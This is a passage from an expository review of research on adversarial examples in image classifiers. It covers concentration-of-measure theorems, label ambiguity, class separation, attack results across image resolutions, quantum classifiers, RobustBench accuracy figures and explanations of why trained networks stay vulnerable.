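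The estimates for images fell as well. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a region containing 5.2% of the images grew to contain 6.3%, compared with 18.1% for the boxes. Doubling ε raised the 6.3% only to 7.3%. Concentration alone therefore does not rule out a classifier with an error rate of about 5% and a robust accuracy of 93.7% at ε = 8/255.

The close match on MNIST also disappeared. With ε = 0.3, a region containing 1.25% of the digits grew to contain only 1.75%, far below the trained network's 10.7%. The network had seemed close to the limit only because the box search was poor. Overfitting cannot explain the low figures, since the researchers measured them on images that the search had not used. At the distances tested, the images in these datasets are not spread out as the theorems require.

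### Ambiguous images

The estimates so far ignore the labels. Shuffling all the labels in a dataset would leave its concentration function unchanged but make the classification task hopeless. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) argues that the search therefore finds error regions that no sensible classifier would have. It proves this for two classes that form normally distributed clusters. The slowest-growing small region lies at the far end of one cluster, where the images are easy to classify, while a trained classifier tends to err near the boundary between the clusters.

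To find more realistic regions, they used a dataset in which many people had labelled each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. An image's label uncertainty is the share of people who rejected the official label plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If the official label is cat, and 70% of people choose cat and 20% choose dog, the uncertainty is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. More than 80% of the test images have an uncertainty below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassified had average uncertainties between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with below 0.1 for all test images.

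Zhang and Evans then searched only for regions with an average score of at least 0.17. For classifiers with an 8% error rate and perturbations of size ε = 8/255, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. They suggest that ambiguous images may explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does.

The 82% limit is an estimate based on the best region that the search found, and a better search could raise it, as happened when half-spaces replaced boxes. This search used unions of cubes, so part of the drop from 90% may reflect a weaker method. The limit also applies only to classifiers that err on ambiguous images, and a future classifier might not. Even if 82% is the true limit, the best network is still 16 percentage points below it.

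In a related test, a robust network could decline to classify the most ambiguous 2% of images. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the maximum of 60.7% possible with so few refusals. Most of the network's failures under attack were therefore on other images.

### Distances between classes

If images of different classes lay very close together, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues looked for pairs this close in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. For every image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, in ℓ∞ distance.

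| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels. In every row, the distance between classes is more than twice the attacker's limit. This also holds for MNIST at the larger limit of 0.3 that many researchers use.

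Yang and colleagues prove that such a gap allows a classifier to be both perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the class that contains the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image stays within r of its own class and more than r from all others, so its label doesn't change. They conclude that the data do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and that the trade-off seen in practice comes from current training methods.

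The theorem requires a gap between the classes across all possible images, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. In high dimensions this is a serious weakness, because random points are far apart whatever their labels. Among 50,000 points drawn uniformly from the 3,072-dimensional cube and labelled at random, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 0.92 apart. That is more than four times the distance for CIFAR-10, even though the classes would overlap completely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements don't establish a gap for the whole distribution, but reply that close pairs must at least be too rare to appear in the test sets.

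Human vision is better evidence that the classes are separate, since people still recognise a photograph after such small changes. But a gap between classes may not help much in training. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that when a flat boundary can separate the classes with a gap on either side, the number of examples needed to learn an accurate boundary can be independent of the dimension, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows in proportion to it.

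### What localisation implies

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what kind of data a robust classifier requires. They assume the data lie in the n-dimensional unit ball and an attacker can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. If some classifier fails under attack on at most a fraction δ of inputs, then at least one class must be localised, meaning that at least 1 − δ of its probability lies in a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If all K classes are equally common, every class satisfies a similar condition, with Kδ in place of δ.

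In the proof, at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability on inputs that are safe from attack, meaning that the classifier labels them correctly and they lie more than ε from any input it labels differently. Expanding this safe set by ε keeps it within the region the classifier assigns to the class. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a lower bound on the volume of an expanded set, then implies that the safe set fills at most a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of that region. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that fraction is about 4 parts in 100 trillion.

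The theorem reverses the direction of the earlier impossibility arguments, since it draws a conclusion about the data from the existence of a robust classifier. Pal and colleagues infer from the robustness of human vision that natural images are probably localised. However, the strength of the theorem's conclusion depends on the classifier. If 95% of the images show dogs and 5% show cats, a program that always answers "dog" is robust on 95% of them, but the region it labels "dog" is the whole space, so C is large and the theorem implies little about how localised the images are.

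Localisation alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set, so a further theorem also requires separation. If each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set, and at most a fraction γ of any class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier fails on at most δ + γ of the inputs under attack. It assigns each set and its surroundings, minus any overlaps, to the corresponding class.

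Pal and colleagues illustrate this on the same sphere Shafahi and colleagues used for their impossibility theorem. One class lies within distance 0.1 of a pole, and its density rises so steeply towards the pole that its points' distances from the pole are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The sphere theorem guarantees nothing for the polar class, because that class's density has no upper limit. A flat cut separates the two classes robustly. In 3,072 dimensions, a cut at distance 0.8 from the pole would protect almost every point against steps of 0.6, since nearly all of the evenly spread class lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from the pole.

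The sphere theorem covers only classes of limited density, so this example does not contradict it. The theorems of Pal and colleagues also do not provide a general method for finding a robust classifier.

Their two conditions still leave a gap, because localisation is only necessary and localisation with separation is only sufficient. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives an exact condition for a particular classifier on a finite dataset. The classifier is robust if and only if at least a fraction 1 − δ of the data can be chosen so that the classifier gives everything within ε of each chosen point that point's correct label. This nearly restates the definition of robustness, but Chu uses it to connect the two conditions. Finding the right subset is NP-hard, so the condition offers no general shortcut for testing a large network.

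### Estimating localisation at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to change the number of pixels while keeping the subject matter the same, then measured localisation and vulnerability. Earlier tests had either compared datasets with different content or, like the enlarged-digit experiment, copied pixels without adding detail. The new study used three datasets: VegSeed (4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of 30 dishes) and ResynthDB (17,411 images from ten image generators, where the task is to name the generator).

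To estimate localisation, the researchers drew a box around all the images of a class, with sides parallel to the class's principal components. They wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), so a larger λ means stronger localisation. Between 32×32 and 96×96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. The class boxes were also smaller than a box around the whole dataset, which for VegSeed had a λ of 0.43 at 32×32.

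These values make the cube theorem useless for such images. A class confined to a volume of exp(−λn) has a peak density U of at least exp(λn), so the theorem can guarantee adversarial examples for at most a fraction

1 − exp(λn − πε²)/(2πε)

of the class. At 32×32 pixels, n is 3,072. With λ = 0.80, λn is about 2,458, and the expression stays below zero until ε reaches about 28. Two random points of the cube are typically only 22.6 apart. An attacker allowed a distance of 28 could turn any picture into a plain grey square, because changing every value to 0.5 never takes more than 27.7.

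A weakness of the box method is that a box has no volume unless there are more images than dimensions. A 96×96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions, and VegSeed has only 300 images per class. The team therefore generated at least 30,000 images for each class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals, making 36 to 100 variants of each. They describe this as a numerical device rather than an attempt to sample the true distribution.

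With barely more images than dimensions, the box is too thin in the directions of least variation. Even for 30,000 independent, normally distributed images, this error would add about 0.4 to λ at 96×96, but only 0.03 at 32×32. Variants of a few hundred originals carry less information than independent images, so the true effect could be larger. Part of the reported rise in λ with resolution may therefore be an artefact. But a box can also exaggerate the volume of a class, because when images lie on a thin curved surface, most of the box around them is empty.

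The conclusion about the cube theorem does not depend on an accurate estimate. At ε = 1 and 32×32 pixels, the theorem stops guaranteeing anything once U reaches 146, which corresponds to λ = 0.0016. The estimate of 0.80 is about 500 times that. The box method cannot show whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, a question the researchers consider generally intractable for real images.

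### Attacks become easier as resolution rises

Since the theory no longer settled the question, the team attacked trained networks, using four network designs and image sizes of 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400 pixels. They trained each design at each size in four ways: without a defence, on adversarial examples, with inputs cleaned by JPEG compression, and with inputs cleaned by a denoising network. Across three datasets, this made 192 networks.

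For each network, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool it on each image. They then recorded the mean squared error (MSE) that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The MSE is the average squared change across all values in an image. The table gives results for the most robust network at each size, with the MSE in millionths. The ℓ2 distances follow from the MSE and the number of values. The last column compares attacks that aim for a specific wrong label with those that accept any wrong label.

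| Dataset | MSE, 64 → 400 pixels a side | ℓ2 distance, 64 → 400 | MSE for a specific label ÷ MSE for any label, 64 → 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 → 43 | 2.9 → 4.6 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Food-30 | 316 → 57 | 2.0 → 5.2 | 3.6 → 2.6 |
| ResynthDB | 71 → 3.1 | 0.9 → 1.2 | 3.5 → 3.9 |

The required MSE fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and 23 for ResynthDB. For ResynthDB at the largest size, the typical change to a pixel value was less than half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in every case except ResynthDB at 400×400, but it did not stop the required MSE from falling.

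The total ℓ2 distance rose, however, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. The cube theorem's guarantee grows with dimension only if peak density stays fixed. In that case, the total distance could have stayed the same and the MSE could have fallen 39-fold. For the best possible classifier of enlarged digits, the MSE does not change. The measured networks fall between these two cases.

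A simple construction suggests that a classifier can avoid this decline. A defender could shrink a 256×256 image to 64×64 by averaging each 4×4 block, then apply the network for small images. Averaging never increases the MSE of a perturbation, so the combination should tolerate about as much MSE as the small-image network does, though it would also have that network's lower accuracy. The best VegSeed network trained directly on 256×256 images tolerated only a ninth as much. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how networks behave as resolution rises, but they don't show that the decline is unavoidable.

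The results for one of the four designs support the same reading. This design uses CLIP, a pretrained image model, and resizes every picture to 224×224 before processing it. The network therefore always receives the same number of values, yet the required MSE still fell as the original pictures grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is geometry, the data or the design of neural networks.

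### Attacks that aim for a specific label

An attacker may want a particular wrong answer, such as one dish mistaken for another chosen in advance. The region with the chosen label can be much smaller than half of the cube, so the original cube theorem doesn't cover this case. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend it by expanding the target region twice. Suppose that every label covers at least a fraction V₀ of the cube. An expansion by

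ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

is enough to bring the target region to about half of the cube, and a further expansion by ε covers all but exp(−πε²) of it. If the attacked class has peak density U, at least a fraction 1 − U·exp(−πε²) of it lies within ε₀ + ε of the target label.

The extra distance ε₀ does not depend on the number of dimensions. It is about 0.86 for a label that covers a tenth of the cube and 1.5 for one that covers a thousandth. For a fixed MSE, ε grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so the extra distance needed to choose the label shrinks towards zero relative to ε.

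In the experiments, targeted attacks always needed a larger MSE than untargeted ones, but they succeeded for every pair of original and target classes. The ratio of targeted to untargeted MSE fell as resolution increased for VegSeed and Food-30, as the theorem suggests. For ResynthDB it fell at first and then rose above its starting value, which the researchers attribute to numerical sensitivity because the perturbations are extremely small. These ratios are averages over targets, which hides some variation. For the hardest target at 400×400, the ratio was 3.2 for VegSeed, 4.4 for Food-30 and 6.5 for ResynthDB.

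The agreement for VegSeed and Food-30 does not confirm the theorem's explanation, because the theorem requires U to stay bounded as the dimension grows, and the team's own localisation estimates show that it does not. For most images, small changes may be enough to make a network output any of many other labels, for reasons unrelated to how evenly the images are spread.

### The same dispute about quantum classifiers

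A quantum classifier assigns labels to the states of a quantum system. A system of n qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, has a state space of d = 2ⁿ dimensions, so concentration of measure looks especially threatening there. Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, applied the argument to states produced by uniformly random quantum operations. Let μ be the classifier's error rate. If attacks that change the operation by up to ε succeed on at most a fraction R of the inputs, then

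ε² < (4/d)·ln(2/(μ(1 − R))).

With an error rate of 1% and R at one half, the bound on ε is 0.15 for 10 qubits and 0.005 for 20. Liu and Wittek also calculate that the number of copies needed to check a state for tampering grows at least as fast as d⁴, which could cancel the potential speed advantage of quantum machine learning.

The weak point is again the assumption that inputs are spread out. Liao, Convy and colleagues (2020), in *Robust in Practice*, replied that practical inputs are never uniformly random states. They considered greyscale images stored with one qubit per pixel. The state of a 20-pixel image then lies in a space of about a million dimensions, but is determined by only 20 brightness values. They also assumed that the images come from a smooth generator with normally distributed inputs, much as Fawzi and colleagues had done for ordinary classifiers.

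For uniformly random states of n qubits, the perturbation that a classifier can withstand shrinks in proportion to 1/2ⁿ, where the size of a perturbation is how well any experiment could tell the original and perturbed states apart. For the encoded images, the corresponding bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 10 to 20 qubits therefore reduces the bound by a factor of about 1.4, compared with about 1,000 for random states.

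Liao and colleagues conclude that quantum classifiers can be useful for real tasks. But their result is an upper bound on robustness, so it removes a reason to expect extreme fragility without proving that any classifier is robust. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) gives concrete examples of small perturbations that fool quantum classifiers too.

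## Why image classifiers have stayed vulnerable

Photographs do not meet the main assumption of the theorems about spheres and cubes, so those theorems do not show that image classifiers must have adversarial examples. Image classifiers still have them, however. Since 2018 researchers have made networks much harder to fool, but nobody has come close to removing the weakness. Several explanations now attribute it to the networks rather than to the shape of the data.

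### Robust accuracy since 2018

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The table lists the years in which the best robust accuracy rose.

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
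|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

A network without any defence gets 94.78% of the unaltered photographs right and none of them under attack.

All these figures are upper bounds, because a better attack may succeed where AutoAttack fails. One defence from 2021 scored 71.28% until an attack transferred from a related network lowered its score to 64.20%. In June 2024 an addition to that year's record network seemed to raise its score to 75.28%, but stronger attacks reduced this to 73.10%, below the network's score without the addition. Four other published defences on the leaderboard have robust accuracy below 2%.

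On ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255, half as much, so the two datasets' figures are not directly comparable. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) raised the best robust accuracy from 59.6% to 71.0% by training a billion-parameter network on more than a billion images. They reduced the computation needed by training first on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with stronger ones. Robust accuracy was still rising at the largest scale they tried. Although they trained only against ℓ∞ changes, robust accuracy against ℓ2 changes of size 2 also rose, from 56.2% to 70.4%.

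The leaderboard has hardly changed since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected its 186 robust networks in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. Progress may have stopped, or researchers may have stopped submitting. Bunzel also compared the networks with undefended ones and found the robust networks less accurate on unaltered photographs. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65%, while the best undefended network reaches 99.5%. On ImageNet, robust networks are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a closely related design.

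These numbers are evidence against explaining the vulnerability by the size of the error region. The undefended CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 5.2% of unaltered photographs and every photograph under attack. The 2024 record network misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered photographs but only 26.3% under attack. A network with a slightly larger error region can therefore be far harder to fool on photographs, whereas on the concentric spheres that Gilmer and colleagues studied, the error rate largely determined how far away the errors were. The record network's robust accuracy is also 20 percentage points below what the half-space estimates of Prescott and colleagues allow.

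### Scaling laws and the human ceiling

The 2024 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula for the loss, which is lower for a more accurate and robust network:

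L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. The researchers also let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With perfect images and unlimited computing power, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

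Even approaching that level would be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. Their record network took a little over 10²¹, hundreds of millions of times fewer.

To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 test images that fooled their best network under attack, first the altered versions and then the originals. They labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly. If they would also have recognised the 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. GPT-4, given the same task, would have scored 85.31%.

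The team classed 727 of the altered images as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly matched their labels. An image counted as valid if one person recognised it with high confidence, or if at least two of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. For instance, an altered picture of a horse might look like another animal to people too.

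Because the benchmark uses the corrupted-instance definition, a network that correctly reports what such a picture now shows still loses a point.

But invalid images account for only part of the gap. Without them, the record network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The network still fails on 1,902 images that the team considered recognisable.

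Both figures are near 90%, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The scaling formula extrapolates far beyond the experiments and describes only one family of networks and one training method. The human figure comes from three researchers, who also misclassified more than a tenth of the original images, so some images were ambiguous before any attack. A ceiling below 100% is plausible for this benchmark, but its exact level is uncertain. Neither figure depends on concentration of measure.

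### Networks with random weights

The theorems about spheres and cubes hold for any classifier but require a particular kind of data. Another group holds for almost any input, but only when the network's weights are random, as they are before training begins.

The simplest case is a network that multiplies each of d input values by a random weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. The weights form a random direction, so the cosine of the angle between that direction and any given image is typically about 1/√d. Moving the image along that direction by about 1/√d of its length is then enough to reverse the output. With 3,072 input values, this is about 1.8% of the image's length.

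*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) summarises how researchers have extended this to deeper networks. Daniely and Shacham proved it for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The proof required a fixed number of layers, each narrower than the one before. They also showed that an attacker can find the adversarial examples by following the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. Bartlett and colleagues, building on work by Bubeck and colleagues, replaced the width condition with a much milder one and showed that a single gradient step is enough. Montanari and Wu then dropped the width condition altogether.

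Daniely's own proof covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. It is simplest when the activation functions are odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output.

1. The random weights of the first layer have no preferred direction, so rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged. Drawing a random network for a fixed image is therefore equivalent to fixing the network and rotating the image at random.
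2. Reversing the sign of every input value reverses the sign of the network's output. At least half of all rotated versions of the image therefore give an output of zero or more, and at least half give zero or less.
3. Rotations of d-dimensional space have concentration of measure, so a small expansion of either half covers nearly all of the rotated images.
4. Almost every rotated image is therefore close to one with the opposite answer. By step 1, the original image is also close to such an image for almost every random network.

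For a fully connected network with d inputs, the theorem gives a probability of at least

1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32)

that an input with the opposite answer lies within τ/√(d−2) of the image's length (unless the output was exactly zero to begin with). In 3,072 dimensions this guarantees a reversal within 23% of the image's length for 99% of random networks. The guaranteed distance shrinks at the same rate as in the simple example, but the constant is much weaker.

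For convolutional networks, d is the number of channels, meaning the number of values at each position. A colour image has only three, so the result guarantees nothing for a network that reads pixels directly. It becomes useful if the first layer cuts the image into large separate patches, since a patch of 16×16 colour pixels has 768 values. Daniely proves a similar result for ReLU, a very common activation function that is not odd, but again only for inputs with many channels and networks of fixed depth. Unlike the earlier proofs, these do not show how to find the adversarial example.

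The spread premise holds exactly in these theorems, because programmers choose the distribution of the initial weights. But a random network does not recognise anything, so the theorems show only that its answers are unstable. Training then makes the weights depend on the data, and can remove much of the initial fragility. Most of the networks on the leaderboard also began with random weights, and some of them now resist three quarters of attacks. The theorems explain why a network might be fragile before training, but researchers need results about trained networks to explain why ordinary training leaves it fragile. Daniely cites proofs by others that cover trained networks with two layers.

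### Patterns that people do not notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, gives one account of what ordinary training does. A classifier learns to use features, which are patterns in the image that go together with a class. Some are robust, such as the outline of a dog's head. Others, which the paper calls non-robust, are faint patterns that predict the class on ordinary photographs but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Training that rewards only accuracy does nothing to stop a network from using non-robust features.

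The key experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used deliberately mislabelled photographs. The researchers picked a random class for each training image in CIFAR-10, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and stored the altered image under that label. A picture that looks like a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

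The labels in this training set look random to a person. Yet the new network classified about 63% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned something from the perturbations that is also present in real photographs.

In a stricter version, Ilyas and colleagues changed each image's label to the next class on the list, so every dog, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible features, such as a dog's shape, would have learned the wrong labels and scored worse than chance, but the new network still got about 44% right.

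This result is strong evidence that perturbations can contain real information about a class. It also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same faint patterns. The explanation does not require the images to be spread out, and high dimension matters only because large images have room for many faint patterns. The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. The new network was also much less accurate than one trained normally, so the faint patterns are only part of what a normal network uses.

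### The inputs that a network is confident about

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli start by asking which of all possible inputs a network confidently classifies as a cat. For each class, they study the set of inputs to which the network gives that class more than 90% probability. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold; "confident set" is a plainer name.

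The researchers sampled a confident set by starting with an image of noise, with every value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A program repeatedly changed the image in the direction that most increased the probability of the class, resetting any value that left the allowed range, until the probability exceeded 90%. They repeated this to collect up to a million images per class.

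They then measured how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is k. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension rises. This measure underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is extremely large, so the researchers treat its results as lower bounds.

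On CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an undefended network and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an undefended network and about 20 for photographs.

CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, gave a similar result. The researchers looked for images that matched "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as well as real photographs typically match a simple caption. The resulting images looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000. The ratio was about the same for a caption of random letters.

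Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently classify exponentially more images as cats than people would. They argue that the set of these images has so many dimensions that it fills most of the image space, so any photograph of a dog is close to an image the network would call a cat.

### The ellipsoid model

To show how dimension could affect distance, they replace the confident set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at a random point of the D-dimensional image cube. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

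(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points of the cube differ in each coordinate by an amount whose square averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so the differences in those directions remain in full, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the distance between the random point and the centre is about √(d/6), and only the part that exceeds the ellipsoid's radius counts.

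In simulations with D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. For comparison, the squared distance between two random points is 512.

The model supports the argument less well than that drop suggests. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by only 1.7, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is four times too far away to explain the attacks. The result also depends heavily on the radii. If the radius were 1 in every direction, a full-dimensional ellipsoid would be at a squared distance of about 470, hardly closer than a single point. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone does not determine distance.

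A network cannot give two classes more than 90% probability on the same image, so the confident sets of ten classes do not overlap and cannot each fill most of the cube's volume. A set can extend in every direction and still have a tiny volume, as a small ball does.

### Comparing 18 networks

If high-dimensional confident sets make networks fragile, more robust networks should have confident sets with fewer dimensions, and those sets should lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracies ranged from 0% to above 70%.

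Both predictions held. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the undefended network to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the squared distance from a noise image to the confident set rose from near zero to about 600. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. For one class, trucks, the researchers also started from real photographs instead of noise, and the distances were only slightly shorter.

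A few samples from the most robust networks were recognisable. For one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, these included horses, dogs and deer, from confident sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively. Most other samples still looked like noise.

The correlation is clear, but part of it comes from how the researchers collected the samples. A tiny change to a noise image is enough to make an undefended network classify it confidently as a cat, so the finished samples are still almost entirely the original noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's, almost exactly the figures for the undefended networks. The further an image must move from the original noise before a network classifies it confidently, the less of that noise remains, so the measured dimension and the measured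 distance are not independent.

For an undefended network, almost any noise image is close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Concentration of measure may help to explain this, because noise images, unlike photographs, are spread evenly over the cube. If the images confidently classified as cats filled a tenth of the cube's volume, 99% of noise images would lie within an ℓ2 distance of about 2.1 of that set. The theorem does not explain why photographs are also close to misclassified images, which is the closeness that matters for adversarial examples.

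The fixed 90% threshold is another difficulty. On photographs they classify correctly, robust networks usually give the correct class only 60–70% probability, while undefended networks often give it 95% or more. With a robust network, the program therefore has to keep going until it finds an image that the network classifies as a cat with more confidence than it does a typical photograph of one. This alone could move the samples farther from the noise and make them more alike.

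Even without these problems, comparing existing networks could not establish the direction of causation. Adversarial training teaches a network not to change its answer after a small perturbation, which makes it harder to turn noise into a confident "cat" and could lower the dimension as a side effect. Salvatore and colleagues point out that none of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension. This makes the correlation more interesting but also means that nobody has tested the cause directly. Researchers could do so by training networks to have low-dimensional confident sets without using adversarial examples, then attacking them.

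The title's claim that robustness *requires* fewer dimensions is also too strong for moderate robustness. One of the 18 networks reached a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though the participation ratios of its confident sets ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. It had most of the robustness of the best networks, but its samples still looked like noise.

The results raise a problem for the simplest version of the account by Ilyas and colleagues. If a robust network merely ignored faint patterns, its answer would be the same with or without them, and its confident sets would remain wide in those directions. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the drop in dimension shows a broader change in what robust networks accept. But the two explanations are compatible. Faint predictive patterns could explain why a small change can make an undefended network confident, and adversarial training could both suppress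 those patterns and make the network more cautious about noise.

### Human vision as a counterexample

Fawzi and colleagues and Pal and colleagues both drew conclusions about photographs from the robustness of human vision. If people can recognise photographs despite any small perturbation, no theorem about all classifiers can rule out classifying them accurately and robustly. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that people are that robust.

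Small perturbations do sway people to some extent. Bartoldson and colleagues recount that Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered images to fool ordinary networks and found that the images also misled people who had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) attacked networks that already had some robustness. The resulting changes were small in ℓ2 distance but still misled people on detailed ImageNet photographs, and extra time did not always help. Guo and colleagues (2022) found that neurons in the primate visual system are also susceptible to adversarial perturbations.

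Adversarial perturbations still affect people much less than they affect networks. Those made for undefended networks mislead people only when they see the image briefly, while the networks fail on every CIFAR-10 photograph at the usual limit on perturbation size. Perturbations made for robust networks work better on people, probably because the attacker can no longer rely on faint patterns and has to change what the picture appears to show. Even then, the three people in Bartoldson and colleagues' study recognised most of the images that had fooled the record network.

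The comparison somewhat favors people, however, because an attacker can use a network's weights to calculate the most damaging change to an image, but nobody can do the same for a human brain. The people in these experiments saw images that were not designed to fool them. Bartoldson and colleagues state that their estimate of about 90% does not measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. People could be less robust than the estimate suggests, and the experiments do not rule out perturbations that would fool almost anyone.

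If the theorems applied to the labels people choose when given plenty of time, nearly every photograph would have a close neighbour in another class. Bartoldson and colleagues' attack found such neighbours for about 280 of the 10,000 test images, where most of the people shown each altered image agreed with the network's wrong answer. No pixel value changed by more than 0.031, whereas Yang and colleagues had found no two CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes closer than 0.21. Images of different classes can therefore be closer together than those in the dataset, but attacks have shown this for only about 3% of the test images.

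## Predicted limits on model size and certified robustness

Most of the theorems discussed so far predict only that adversarial examples exist. Two other arguments from concentration of measure predict how many parameters a smooth model needs and how large a perturbation one method can prove a model robust to.

### The universal law of robustness

A network can match every training label and still change its output abruptly between training examples. The Lipschitz constant measures this abruptness as the largest ratio of a change in the output to the ℓ2 change in the input that caused it, so a smooth model has a small Lipschitz constant.

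Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it. Suppose that there are n training examples with d-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1. The labels contain noise, and σ² is the part of their variance that the inputs cannot predict. The model comes from a family with p parameters of moderate size, in which small changes to the parameters change the outputs only slightly. If a model's mean squared error on the training data is at least ε below σ², then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least about

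ε·√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Keeping the Lipschitz constant moderate therefore requires about nd parameters, whereas n can be enough for fitting alone.

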